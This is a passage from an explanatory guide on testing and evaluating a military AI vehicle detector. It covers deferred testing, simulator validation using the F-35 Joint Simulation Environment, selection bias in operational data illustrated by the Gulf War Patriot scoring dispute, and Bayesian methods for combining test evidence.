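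The manual was still in force in July 2026, when *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official online list of the renamed Department of War, showed it with its original date and no changes. The Defense Acquisition University had recorded no change to the parent instruction by late June. A revision of the test policies is due by the end of 2026, so planners should check the list again before relying on the exclusions.

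### What may wait until after fielding

Some questions can be answered only after troops have used a system for months. The Department of Defense notes that operators often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over their tasks, and suggests that planners consider evaluating the operators as well as the system after fielding. A two-week trial will not show whether, after half a year, analysts stop looking at the parts of the screen the system has not marked. Other questions could be answered earlier, but only by keeping a useful system from troops who need it.

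Planners deciding which tests can wait should ask how bad a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether ordinary use would reveal it. Testing the detector on hay bales can wait, for example, because if it draws boxes around them in a new region, the analysts will notice within an hour and ignore the boxes or switch it off.

Missed vehicles are a harder case because no box alerts the analyst to the error. How much a miss matters depends on how headquarters uses the video. When analysts treat the detector as a prompt and search the screen themselves, they may still find the vehicle. But if a commander sends a supply convoy down a road because no boxes appeared on it, one missed armoured carrier could kill people, and nobody would discover the miss until the carrier opened fire. Before first fielding, the programme should either have evidence about using the detector this way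 or forbid it.

Forbidding a use is often the easiest solution, and a legitimate one. The decision authority could field the detector for bare ground only, ban its use for clearing routes, and lift each restriction when a test supports it. This works only if the company knows about the restrictions and someone checks that it observes them, so a warning deep in a manual is not enough.

Regular checks can also reveal failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, the weekly labelling in the detector's plan should start to show a fall in recall over ploughed fields within weeks. The question can wait for these checks if the harm that could happen in those weeks is tolerable and reversible; otherwise, the checks come too late to help.

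Before the first company gets the detector, the testers should have shown that the ground station records the video, that the labellers can access it, and that a soldier can reinstall the previous version in the field in, say, ten minutes. According to the guidebook, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires a programme to show before fielding that it can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. The guidebook is inconsistent about which programmes need the directive's review. One passage describes it as a process for autonomous weapons, and another calls it mandatory for all AI programmes. The detector is not a weapon, but its planners would do well to follow the rule anyway.

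Programmes cannot defer all their evidence, because they need safety, interoperability and cybersecurity certificates before operational testing and again before fielding, whatever planners think of the risks. Where evidence can be deferred, the guidebook recommends fielding in phases, to a limited group of users or with limited functions, and agreeing on the performance thresholds at which someone must intervene.

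Every question that the planners defer should have a deadline and a named person responsible for answering it. If the answer has not arrived by the deadline, permission to use the system should lapse. In the meantime the troops bear the risk, which is a serious objection to deferring anything.

### Two plans that would fail

In the first bad plan, the programme collects all the data it can without stating what claims the data should support. The contractor streams every flight to a server, and a dashboard shows accuracy, precision, recall, response time and hours of use. At the fielding meeting, the contractor reports that the detector is 98% accurate. The Department of Defense defines accuracy as the percentage of classifications that are correct. Suppose the software cuts the video into 10,000 image tiles, of which 200 contain a vehicle. A detector that never draws a box would be right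 about the other 9,800 tiles and score 98% without finding any vehicles.

The dashboard also shows recall, so a careful official might catch this. But since nobody agreed beforehand which figure would decide whether to field the system, each side can pick the one it prefers. The planners could fix the plan by starting from the fielding decision and working back to the two figures it needs, recall and false boxes per hour. They might then be able to stop collecting half the data.

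The second bad plan has many claims. One is that the detector gives commanders trusted awareness of enemy vehicles in all environments. No result could count against this claim because it contains no number, comparison or list of environments. A better version would be that analysts with the detector report at least ten more of every 100 vehicles on bare ground, by day and night, than analysts without it.

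The same plan says that the detector will never freeze the analyst's video. This claim is clear, and a single freeze would disprove it, but no number of flights could prove it. The guidebook draws the same distinction when it asks testers to check that a requirement is testable in principle and that they can build a workable test programme for it. If the video doesn't freeze in 300 flights, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it freezes on fewer than one flight in 100. The planners could adopt that as the claim if the company can spare 300 flights. If it can't, they could claim fewer than one in 30, which would require 90 flights without a freeze.

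## Checking a digital model before counting its results

A drone company would need weeks to make ninety flights to look for frozen video, but a computer could simulate them overnight. The simulated flights would be evidence about the detector only if the simulated radio link failed when the real one would, so someone has to compare the two links before the results count.

### The shared record, the thread and the twin

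Simulation is one part of digital engineering, in which engineers design and manage a system through linked models and data instead of documents. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026), the Pentagon issued an instruction in December 2023 calling for digital engineering across the life of its acquisition programmes, but GAO found two years later that the rules for most weapons testing largely omitted its tools. Congress had already ordered an independent review of the Pentagon's use of digital engineering in testing. *Digital Engineering Capability to Automate Testing and Evaluation* (2024) is the resulting report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense.

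Digital engineers keep an "authoritative source of truth", a shared store of the system's current design and its past changes. For the vehicle detector, the store would hold the camera's specification, the radio's data rate, the software version and the 80% requirement, and engineers and testers would work from the same entries. The store would also be a target for attackers, and the task force warned that an attacker who altered a model might be harder to notice than one who stole a large amount of data.

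A digital thread links the entries across the system's life. One thread might link the 80% requirement to the third version of the detector, the footage testers used, and the 340 vehicles the detector found. If the contractor later changes how the drone compresses its video, a tester can follow the links to every result that relied on the old compression, instead of depending on someone to remember them.

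A digital twin, which models one particular drone, is accurate only while engineers keep it up to date. If a mechanic replaces the camera and nobody records the change, the twin no longer matches the aircraft and its predictions get worse. Twins are most useful for hardware, because hardware wears and software does not. Testers can run an exact copy of the detector's software on any suitable computer, but they have to simulate everything around it, especially the video.

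Testers can also simulate only part of the scene, as Collins and Senechal proposed with their mixed ranges, known as live, virtual and constructive. Adding fifty simulated lorries to a live flight is a cheap way to see whether that many vehicles overwhelm the analyst. But the detector can respond to the extra lorries only if the computer draws them into the video, and the test then depends on how well it draws them.

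### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification means checking that the simulator was built as intended, for example that the simulated camera has the specified field of view. Validation means comparing the simulator with the real world. Accreditation is the official finding that the simulator is good enough for a stated use. The Defense Science Board task force complained that programmes often treat all three as a single chore and leave it until the money has run out.

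*DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the procedure for any simulation whose results will replace live data otherwise needed for an operational or live-fire test. The test agency first writes down what it will use the simulator for and how much error it can accept. For the detector, the use might be to estimate recall on bare ground at different times of day, to within ten percentage points. A use such as "supporting the evaluation of the detector" would be too vague for the validators to check.

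The simulator's manager then plans the validation with the agency. The plan lists the measurements to compare, the conditions to vary, and any missing conditions that could matter, such as dust on the lens. DOT&E advises testers to focus on whether the whole simulation represents the real system, since parts that work separately may not work together.

Live trials come next, under conditions that match the simulated ones. Planners calculate beforehand how many trials they need. They are not allowed to validate a model with data they used to create, fit or train it.

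Suppose the agency decides, before any flights, to accept the simulator at each time of day only if the whole 95% range for its error lies within ten points. The illustrative results might look like this:

| Time of day | Found in simulation, of 2,000 | Found live, of 200 | Simulated minus live | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1,760 (88%) | 172 (86%) | 2 points | −3 to 7 |
| Midnight | 1,680 (84%) | 164 (82%) | 2 points | −4 to 8 |
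| Dusk | 1,660 (83%) | 132 (66%) | 17 points | 10 to 24 |

The simulator passes at noon and midnight and fails at dusk. Over all three times, it gives a recall of 85%, while the real figure is 78%, so a programme that looked only at the simulated total would have passed a detector that misses its requirement. (The ranges treat each vehicle as a separate trial, so convoys would widen them.)

The number of live vehicles matters as much as the size of the gap. If the testers had logged only 50 vehicles at noon and the detector had found 43, the gap would still be two points, but its range would run from about −8 to 12 and the simulator would fail. It should fail, because so small a trial cannot rule out a large error. Some testers instead check whether the difference between simulated and live results is statistically significant, but with few enough vehicles almost no difference is significant,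 so nearly any simulator passes.

Running more simulations would not correct the dusk result. The Department of Defense distinguishes random uncertainty, which shrinks as samples are added, from systematic error, which does not. Simulating 200,000 lorries at dusk would give a precise figure that was still 17 points too high. The engineers might find that they had drawn the shadows too short and lengthen them until the simulated recall fell to 67%. They would then have to fly at dusk again to check the correction, because they had tuned the simulator to match the original 200 vehicles.

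The agency could so far accredit this simulator only for bare ground at noon and midnight. Snow is outside the range because nobody has compared the simulator with real results there. The department allows testers to extrapolate from physical laws in some cases, if they understand the limits and quantify the uncertainty. That could work for the radio, whose signal weakens with distance in a well-understood way, but no comparable law predicts a neural network's recall in snow.

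For programmes that DOT&E oversees, a simulator must be accredited before the runs whose results will count, unless DOT&E waives the rule. Data from later live tests feeds back into the simulator, which should predict each test's outcome beforehand. Even an accredited simulator cannot replace the operational test that the law requires. How much weight to give its results relative to live ones is a separate statistical problem.

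### When the physics is right and the picture is wrong

A simulated lorry may have the right size, temperature and shadow, and look real to an analyst, but the detector may still react to it differently. The detector may have learned to associate vehicles with grain from the camera's sensor or the blocky edges that video compression leaves. If the simulated video is too clean, the detector could miss lorries that it would find in real footage. If the computer pastes each lorry into the scene with a slightly sharp outline, the detector might find nearly all of them in simulation and do much worse in the field.

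Engineers call this the simulation-to-reality gap. It can raise or lower a score, so a bad simulated result does not prove that the detector is bad. The gap is also hard to spot by eye. The Department of Defense suggests expert review as one alternative when live data are missing, and a radio expert may well notice that a simulated signal carries too far. But an expert reviewing simulated video is checking whether it looks real to a person, not whether the network responds to it as it would to real video.

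A better check is to rebuild real flights in the simulator, with each vehicle at the same place and angle and in the same light, and compare the results vehicle by vehicle. Suppose the detector missed 28 of the 200 vehicles in the live noon flights and 24 in the rebuilt ones, but missed only four vehicles both times. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about three. The simulator's average is close to the live one, but it barely predicts which vehicles the detector will miss, so there is little reason to trust it when conditions change.

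The contractor may also have trained the detector on video from the same simulator, as developers sometimes do when real footage is scarce. The detector's score in the simulator would then be too high. The department's rule against reusing data covers the data behind the simulator, so the test agency has to ask separately whether the contractor used the simulator to develop the detector. The agency should also repeat at least some of the comparison for each release, since a retrained network may respond to different details in the same simulated video.

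Where possible, testers can avoid the problem by using real images. They could pass recorded drone footage through a simulated radio link, and then they would only have to validate the link. To test for snow this way, they would still need footage of vehicles in snow.

The Defense Science Board task force listed autonomous systems and human behaviour among the subjects that still need real-world tests, because people do not understand their complexities well enough to model them. The dogfighting program that won in simulation and then alarmed its safety pilots is a fair example.

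### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The largest public test of these ideas involves the F-35. Part of the aircraft's initial operational test, which began in 2018, took place over open-air ranges, where emulators imitated enemy radars. But the test plan also required 64 trials against modern fielded threats, as DOT&E reported in 2019. The ranges did not have those systems, so testers needed a simulator to make the test realistic enough.

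Pilots fly simulated F-35s in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. A model called the F-35-in-a-box represents the aircraft and its mission systems, and other models represent the battlefield, the threats and friendly forces. The validators compared the performance of the simulator and its components with flight-test data.

In 2015 the F-35 programme office moved the work from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, to a government team, and DOT&E dates the repeated delays from then. The 64 trials were due to finish in September 2020, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*. In its annual report for fiscal 2022, DOT&E estimated that they would finish at the end of August 2023 and considered even that date at risk.

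The simulator was accredited on 1 September 2023, eight years after the transfer, which included the time spent building it as well as checking it. The trials began and ended that same month, with the last on 21 September according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, in the next year's report, lists 11 trials of defending against aircraft, 22 of defending against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

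The accreditation had limitations, and the simulator went into the trials with 65 known deficiencies in its models of the aircraft, the battlefield and other forces. DOT&E reviewed how the team had compensated for them and judged that the testing would be adequate. It says the F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulator, while AFOTEC says that it finalised the accreditation itself. Both accounts may describe parts of one process, since the programme office's certificate of readiness relied on a recommendation from the test agencies. The manual issued the following year makes the test agency the accreditation authority for operational tests. Anyone reviewing a simulator should find out who signed the accreditation and whether that person was also responsible for the schedule.

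The trials completed the operational test needed for a production decision. DOT&E issued a classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. By the time the trials ended, however, contractors had built more than 900 F-35s, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The results may have taught pilots and planners a lot about fighting modern air defences, but they came too late to affect most of those purchases. The effectiveness findings are classified, so the public record does not show how well the aircraft did.

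Outsiders also have trouble judging how far to trust the simulator. The Defense Science Board task force considered models too immature to replace real-world testing in several areas, including stealth and electronic warfare, which are central to the F-35's missions. But no test range had the threats, so testers had to choose between an imperfect simulation and no trials against them.

DOT&E's main assessment covered one configuration of the aircraft, while the programme was already developing newer software. Work on the first accreditation delayed preparations for the next. The programme office began putting the newer software into the simulator in August 2024 and planned to complete accreditation in fiscal 2026, more than a year later. The vehicle detector, which has a new release every six months, would have gone through at least two versions in that time.

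### Do models save time and money?

The Department of Defense (2024) claimed in a plan to spread modern engineering tools that these tools could shorten design, development and testing, "perhaps by years". The Defense Science Board task force also concluded that digital engineering, properly applied, had improved the cost, schedule and performance of complex programmes.

The task force's best example was the T-7A trainer, which by its calculation needed about five years to get from programme start to operational testing, against a median of eight for 37 other programmes. Boeing, which builds the aircraft, credited digital engineering with cutting assembly hours by 80% and the time it spent developing and verifying software by 50%. But the comparison sets a training aircraft against programmes from all the services, and the T-7A later had problems with its escape system and flight-control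 software, among other things. By the time of the 2024 report, the Air Force had delayed the aircraft's first operational use from 2024 to 2027.

The task force did not validate the figures in its case studies, most of which came from the programmes themselves or from industry and government reports. Its summary table includes time savings of "20% to 400%", although a time saving cannot exceed 100%. The task force also cites a review of the research literature in which fewer than 1% of papers had measured the benefits of model-based engineering, and two-thirds of those that claimed benefits offered no supporting evidence. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a ballpark figure of around 20% for the saving. The task force recommended that an independent third party collect verifiable data, which is hard to reconcile with its confidence that the benefits had been demonstrated.

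Whether a simulator saves money depends heavily on how often testers have to check it again. Suppose a simulator for the vehicle detector costs $3 million to build and validate. It cuts the cost of live tests from $900,000 to $400,000 a release, but comparing it with fresh flights adds $200,000 each time. The programme saves $300,000 a release and recovers its investment after ten releases, or five years. If the comparison costs $500,000, the programme never recovers its investment. The simulator might still be worth having for tests that nobody can fly, which was the reason for building the JSE.

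## Judging data from operations against data from designed tests

Once a drone company has the vehicle detector, every flight produces evidence, and no one has to validate simulated lorries or radio links first. Within a month, the company may film more vehicles than the test agency could afford to stage in a year. But testers don't choose where the drones fly or what the enemy does, and for most flights nobody knows how many vehicles were there.

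### What testers control and what the enemy controls

In a designed test, the opposing force logs the position of every vehicle, so testers know the right answer (the ground truth). Testers can also change one thing at a time. If they send the same lorries down the same road at noon and at dusk, any consistent difference in the score probably comes from the light. A company at war may fly at dusk mainly when it expects an attack, so a difference between its noon and dusk scores could come from the light or from what the enemy is doing.

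In a week, testers can stage forty encounters with lorries hidden under camouflage nets in snow, while a company on operations might meet three in a winter. But testers can stage only the conditions they have thought of. Their opposing force is also limited to the vehicles and tactics it knows, and it has only the length of the trial to adapt. In operations, an enemy that has lost lorries to drones for a month will start hiding them differently.

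By the Army's account, the Patriot air-defence missile's engineering tests against missile targets before the 1991 Gulf War were completely successful. In the war, Iraq fired the Al-Hussein, a Soviet Scud missile that its engineers had lengthened and given a lighter warhead to increase its range. It flew at about 2.0 to 2.2 kilometres a second, against 1.6 to 1.8 for the Soviet missiles Patriot was designed to stop, according to Davis's testimony to Congress, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). It also tended to break up on the way down, leaving a stream of debris behind the warhead. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992). The testers had known exactly what they were shooting at, but their targets did not represent the Al-Hussein.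 Patriot faced the Al-Hussein itself in the war, but nobody could say reliably afterwards how often it had hit one.

Operations usually produce a larger sample than designed tests, but repeated sightings of the same few lorries inflate the count, much as a convoy does in a trial.

Secrecy affects both test data and operational data. Testers can plan for it by flying over a closed range and getting security clearances for the labellers in advance, and they can try a new mode that a unit would not want to reveal to an enemy. Operational video may show where a unit flew and what it was looking for, so the people best placed to check it independently may not be allowed to see it.

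### What the detector's alerts leave out

Suppose the company's cameras pass over 1,000 vehicles in a month. The detector draws boxes around 700 of them and another 70 around rocks, sheds and shadows. The analysts check every box and report that 700 of 770 were correct, or 91%.

The figure is right, but it measures only precision. The detector found 70% of the vehicles, below its 80% requirement, and the analysts could check boxes for years without discovering this, because a missed vehicle has no box. If the next version boxed 500 of the 1,000 vehicles and 15 other objects, the same review would show an improvement to 97%.

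This is selection bias, because the records that reach the evaluators are not representative of what happened. The bias is severe here because a record exists only when the detector has responded. Milder forms are common. Analysts may save only the clips that interest them, or switch the detector off in snow because it annoys them, leaving mostly records from good weather. If jamming cuts the video link, the ground station may record nothing from the flights that were hardest for the detector.

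To estimate how many vehicles the detector missed, someone has to check frames where it drew no boxes. Suppose the rest of the month's video comes to 50,000 frames, of which 300 each show one missed vehicle. Labellers who examine 1,000 of these frames, chosen at random, should expect to find about six misses. Each sampled frame represents 50, so if they find six, the estimated total is 300. Adding the 700 vehicles the detector found gives 1,000, so it found an estimated 70%.

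Six is a small number, though, and chance could easily have made it three or ten. The 95% interval for the total number of misses runs from roughly 110 to 650. The detector could therefore have found as many as 86% of the vehicles (700 of 810) or as few as 52% (700 of 1,350). The 80% requirement lies inside that range, so this audit cannot settle whether the detector fails it, but it does show a risk of failure that the 91% figure concealed.

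A larger audit could settle the question. If the labellers examined 4,000 frames and found 24 misses, the interval would run from about 61% to 78%, entirely below the requirement. At ten seconds a frame, the audit would take about eleven hours.

Both calculations assume that the labellers notice every vehicle in the frames. If they overlook one in three, they will typically find four misses in the first audit, and the estimate rises to 78%. The labellers also see only what the camera recorded, so both they and the detector may miss a lorry under a good net, which the field trial would have counted. Even if the detector performed equally well in both settings, the audit would probably give the higher score, and evaluators should allow for this before treating a difference as an improvement.

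The detector's plan calls for labelling a random hour of video each week. Sixty separate minutes from different flights would be more informative than one continuous hour, in which a single parked lorry might stay in view for ten minutes.

### When something else explains the difference

Suppose that thorough audits have established how many vehicles two companies encountered. Company A uses the old version of the detector, which found 255 of 300 vehicles on bare ground and 60 of 100 in snow. Company B uses the new version, which found 88 of 100 on bare ground and 195 of 300 in snow. The old version found 79% overall and the new one 71%, yet the new one did better both on bare ground (88% against 85%) and in snow (65% against 60%). Its overall rate is lower only because Company B encountered most of its vehicles in snow.

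Snow is a confounder here, meaning it differs between the groups and also affects the score. If someone recorded the ground conditions, evaluators can correct for snow by comparing the versions separately on each kind of ground. They cannot correct for a difference nobody recorded, such as one company having more experienced pilots who hold the camera steadier.

If the ground station kept the original video, testers can avoid both problems by running the old and new versions on the same footage, as the detector's plan already requires before each update. Replay does not show how analysts would have reacted to the new version's boxes. To measure that, testers could have the ground station choose a version at random before each flight, provided both were already safe to use.

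Damage data from the Gulf War are an example of confounding. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, compared damage in Israel before and after Patriot batteries arrived. According to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), he found more damage afterwards, though the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison was good grounds for doubting the near-perfect record then being claimed, but it was a weaker measure of how well Patriot worked, because the number of Scuds and the places they fell could also have changed.

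### How the Army scored Patriot

Patriot crews fired at about 44 Scuds in the war, according to Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists that the American Physical Society appointed to examine the dispute. The exact number was secret. Official estimates of how many Scuds Patriot had stopped fell repeatedly. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* gives General Norman Schwarzkopf's early count, the physicists trace the Army's revisions, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) gives the last row.

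| Date | Source of the figure | Share of engaged Scuds |
|---|---|---|
| Early claim | General Schwarzkopf | 33 of 33 stopped |
| March 1991 | Army | 96% stopped |
| May 1991 | Army | 69% stopped |
| April 1992 | Army, second study | 59% stopped; high confidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead in 25% |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead in about 9% |

GAO's 9%, about four Scuds, counts only the cases with strong evidence and is not an estimate of how many Scuds Patriot stopped. GAO found weaker evidence for another 16%, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The House Committee on Government Operations gives the Army's figure as 52% and the physicists give it as 59%, probably because the committee counted only destroyed Scuds and the physicists included those that the Army said Patriot had diverted or weakened.

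Crews in the field had judged kills partly by a signal from Patriot's computer. A Patriot missile could destroy a target without hitting it, by exploding nearby and throwing out metal fragments. But its fuse could trigger at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to work, and the computer would still signal a probable kill.

The Army also relied on damage surveys. Davis, who directed GAO's work on the Army, testified that a draft laboratory report assumed Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage on the ground. Some units had not looked for damage. A single engineer did the survey work in Saudi Arabia, and in 24 days in February and March 1991 he covered about a third of the engagements there. He reached the sites days or weeks after the engagements, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. A photograph that supposedly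 showed a disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet of telephone reports, in which operators sometimes claimed to have destroyed more warheads than there were missiles. The officer who kept it told GAO that he meant it only for tracking events.

Ground surveys could mislead even when investigators carried them out. House investigators found that some Scuds broke up and landed as duds even though no one had fired at them. A dud that landed after a Patriot launch was therefore weak evidence of a hit, but the Army had cited such duds as crucial evidence.

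Better records were possible. Many air-defence radars had built-in recorders, but crews generally ran Patriot without them, apparently for fear that they would cause malfunctions. Operators could print tracking data by pressing a button, but had to remember to do so during an attack. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service review, found printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills the Army claimed. Hildreth also criticised the Army for scoring each engagement as a hit or a miss, with no category for uncertain results, though the second study did score two engagements as "unknown".

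Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis analysed television news footage. A Scud could travel about 70 metres between two frames, and a Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres to be lethal, so the footage could not confirm a hit, but it could reveal a clear miss when the explosion was hundreds of metres away. Postol and Lewis scored 27 to 29 of the engagements and found no destroyed warheads.

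Experts whom GAO (1992) consulted that autumn considered the footage unreliable because it lacked depth and had poor picture quality. The physicists' panel later reviewed the technical objections in detail and found them largely unconvincing, though one member still had reservations about which bright object in the footage was the warhead. The panel did not score the tapes itself.

The tapes were also a biased sample, since news crews often filmed from hotel roofs. The panel's strongest argument holds despite this bias. By the MIT scoring, the footage contained at least 26 failures, but the Army admitted only 18 in the whole war. Even if every other engagement succeeded, Patriot stopped at most 18 of 44 Scuds, or 41%. If the MIT scoring is correct, the Army's 59% success rate must be wrong.

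The Army's defence was that this was "a war, not a test range", and that it had collected the best data it could. This defence has some merit, but the Israelis surveyed damage quickly after each attack and attached recorders to a few Patriot units late in the war. They had the advantage of working in their own country, mostly in a city. Israeli officials later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

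The Patriot programme office did the Army's scoring with help from Raytheon, which made the missile. Sullivan and colleagues recommended that a new weapon's developer and manufacturer should never be the only ones to judge its performance in war. In 1994, the society offered to combine the television footage with the Army's secret data, but the Pentagon declined because it thought another review would add little. The Army had still not released its score for each Scud when the panel published its findings, so outsiders could not check where the two sets of scores disagreed.

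Other weapons had the same problem as Patriot. GAO's later review of the air campaign, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), concluded that many claims for the F-117 aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated or impossible to verify.

### What to record before the first unit gets the system

A flight cannot be recorded afterwards, so the programme has to decide before fielding which data to record. Five kinds of record would allow the detector's use after fielding to count as evidence.

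| Record | What the ground station or evaluators keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Original video without boxes, with time, place, weather and link quality | Testers cannot replay flights or separate snow from bare ground |
| Model version | Version number and settings, including how sure the detector must be before it draws a box | Results from different versions get mixed |
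| Operator action | Each box the analyst accepts or dismisses, and each time anyone switches the detector off | Evaluators depend on memory |
| Outcome | What a patrol or later flight found, or "unknown" | A lack of reports counts as success |
| Random audit | Frames chosen by software and labelled by people who have not seen the boxes | Only the alerts get checked |

Systems need to record operators' actions automatically because people under stress misremember what they did. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. As Hildreth recounts, one operator pressed the wrong button 23 times and later reported pressing the right one a few times. The radar tapes also showed that officers had been wrong about whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

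Automatic recording also limits the burden on the crew. If an analyst already clicks to dismiss a false box, the system can log that click, and no one has to fill in a form later. Sullivan and colleagues thought that collecting data could not be the operators' highest priority in combat, and suggested assigning technical staff to units to do it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, similarly recommends training some testers to work inside operational units. Units would have to feed and protect these people, so a small unit may prefer automatic logs and occasional visits.

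The programme should run the operational test with the recorder on. Any effect it has on the detector's speed will show up then, and crews will have less reason to turn the recorder off later.

Bandwidth limits what the company can send home. Forty hours of video a day at five megabits a second comes to 90 gigabytes, which would take 100 hours to send over a link of two megabits a second. An audit sample of 1,000 still images, at 200 kilobytes each, would take about 13 minutes. The ground station can therefore store the full video on removable drives and send only the sample and the logs. The software must choose the sample at random from all the unflagged video, including frames in which it detected nothing. The log should also list every flight that has no video, with the reason, so that evaluators know how many difficult flights are missing.

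At the same stage, the programme must decide how to handle classified data. If the detector's video is secret, the programme must get security clearances for enough labellers to do the audits and give them a system for viewing the video. The National Academies recommend keeping data of every classification level on "zero-trust" networks, which check every user and device, even those already inside. Where outsiders cannot see the video, the programme could still release the score for each flight, much as the physicists asked the Army to do for each Scud.

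The contract must give the government the right to use the logs. Otherwise the contractor might store them in a format that only its own tools can read, or charge for access. The Air Force has at times lost a year negotiating for contractors' test data. The National Academies recommend standard contract options that cover machine-readable data, ownership and licences. The government would also want the right to give the logs to independent evaluators and to keep running old versions of the detector, which it needs to replay flights.

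The contractor will reasonably want the same video to improve the detector, but the programme should first set aside a random share of the flights for independent testing.

### What use shows that a range test cannot

Operational data is strongest for failures that can be logged automatically. If the detector freezes the analyst's video, the ground station can record the freeze even if no one knows where the vehicles were. Flying 300 sorties without a freeze would support a claim of fewer than one freeze in 100 flights, but a test agency may struggle to fly that many. A busy unit could fly 3,000 in a year, and if none had a freeze, that would support a claim of fewer than about one in 1,000, at least under that year's conditions.

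The planners deferred the question of whether analysts grow less attentive over the months. Logs would also help answer it by showing whether analysts accept nearly every box or have switched the detector off. The same logs would show how much of the flying took place in snow, which testers would otherwise have to guess.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI, used operator feedback to refine its fielded models, according to the National Academies. Such feedback is useful for finding false alarms and awkward interfaces, but it cannot replace random audits.

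Long or unexpected use can reveal faults that testers had no reason to look for. During the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track the Scud that hit a barracks there. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced this to a software error that grew as the system ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. According to GAO, the Army had never expected Patriot to operate continuously for long periods.

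Two weeks earlier, Army officials had received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy after eight hours of running. They had the software corrected, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Since the error grew with running time, an order to restart the batteries every few hours would probably have kept it small while they waited.

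## Combining evidence across test phases with statistics

By the time a drone company receives the vehicle detector, the programme may have conflicting test scores. Suppose the detector found 90 of 100 vehicles in a developmental test. The test agency could then afford only 20 of the planned 400 vehicles in the operational test, and the detector found 16. The developmental score of 90% is well above the 80% requirement, but the operational score exactly meets it, and one more miss would have lowered it to 75%. An official could ignore the developmental test because engineers ran it on clean footage, or add the two tests together and get 106 of 120. Statisticians also have methods that fall between these two options.

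In *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, Sieck and Kolsti (2023) explain that a Bayesian analysis directly gives officials the figure they usually want, the probability that a system meets its requirement. One of their examples is a 92% chance that a mortar's range exceeds its threshold. A conventional test instead produces a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the system in fact fell short. Sieck and Kolsti also expect Bayesian methods to give more precise estimates from small tests and sometimes to allow testing to stop early. They base these expectations on how the methods work and report no savings from an actual programme.

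### Updating an estimate with new results

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a curve showing how plausible each possible value of the detector's recall is before the test. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every recall from 0 to 100% as equally plausible.

The test result is more likely at some values of recall than at others. If the true recall were 80%, the detector would find exactly 16 of 20 vehicles about 22% of the time. If it were 95%, that would happen about 1.3% of the time, and at 50% less than 0.5%. To apply Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies the prior plausibility of each recall by the chance of the observed result at that recall, then rescales the curve so that its total area is 1. The new curve is called the posterior.

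The beta-binomial model makes the posterior easy to calculate from counts of hits and misses. If the recall is *r*, the chance of finding 16 vehicles and missing four is proportional to r¹⁶(1 − r)⁴. Analysts usually describe the prior with a beta curve, whose height is proportional to rᵃ⁻¹(1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹. The uniform prior is the beta curve with *a* and *b* both equal to 1. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, so the posterior is another beta curve, with the number of vehicles found added to *a* and the number missed added to *b*. Here, *a* = 1 + 16 = 17 and *b* = 1 + 4 = 5.

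The area under the new curve above 80% is 0.41, so on the operational test alone the detector is slightly more likely to fall short of its requirement than to meet it. The curve's average is 17/22, or 77%, and 95% of its area lies between about 58% and 92%. The average is below the observed 80% because a uniform prior has the same effect as adding two vehicles to the test, one found and one missed.

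The posterior from one batch of vehicles can serve as the prior for the next. Testing ten vehicles in the morning and ten in the afternoon gives the same answer as testing all twenty at once, so the method appeals to anyone who wants to accumulate evidence over a system's life.

### Giving the developmental test less weight

If the analyst updates on the developmental test and then the operational test, the settings become 107 and 15, and the probability that the detector meets its requirement rises to 0.99. This approach, called full pooling, gives a lorry in clean laboratory footage the same weight as one hidden by an opposing force and filmed over a bad data link.

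A power prior gives the older data less weight. The analyst raises the likelihood of the developmental result to a power between 0 and 1, which for hits and misses means multiplying both counts by that power. With a power of 0.2, 90 found and 10 missed become 18 found and 2 missed. The settings are then 1 + 18 + 16 = 35 and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the probability is 0.74.

| Weight on the developmental test | It counts as | Average recall | Probability of meeting 80% |
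|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 77% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 9 of 10 | 81% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 18 of 20 | 83% | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 27 of 30 | 85% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 45 of 50 | 86% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 90 of 100 | 88% | 0.99 |

Every row uses the same two tests. If the decision authority wants a probability of at least 0.8, the detector fails at a weight of 0.2 and passes at 0.3, so whoever chooses the weight in effect decides whether the detector passes.

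A larger operational test would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the detector had found 320 of the planned 400 vehicles, the probability would be 0.48 without the developmental data, 0.58 at a weight of 0.2, and 0.86 with full pooling.

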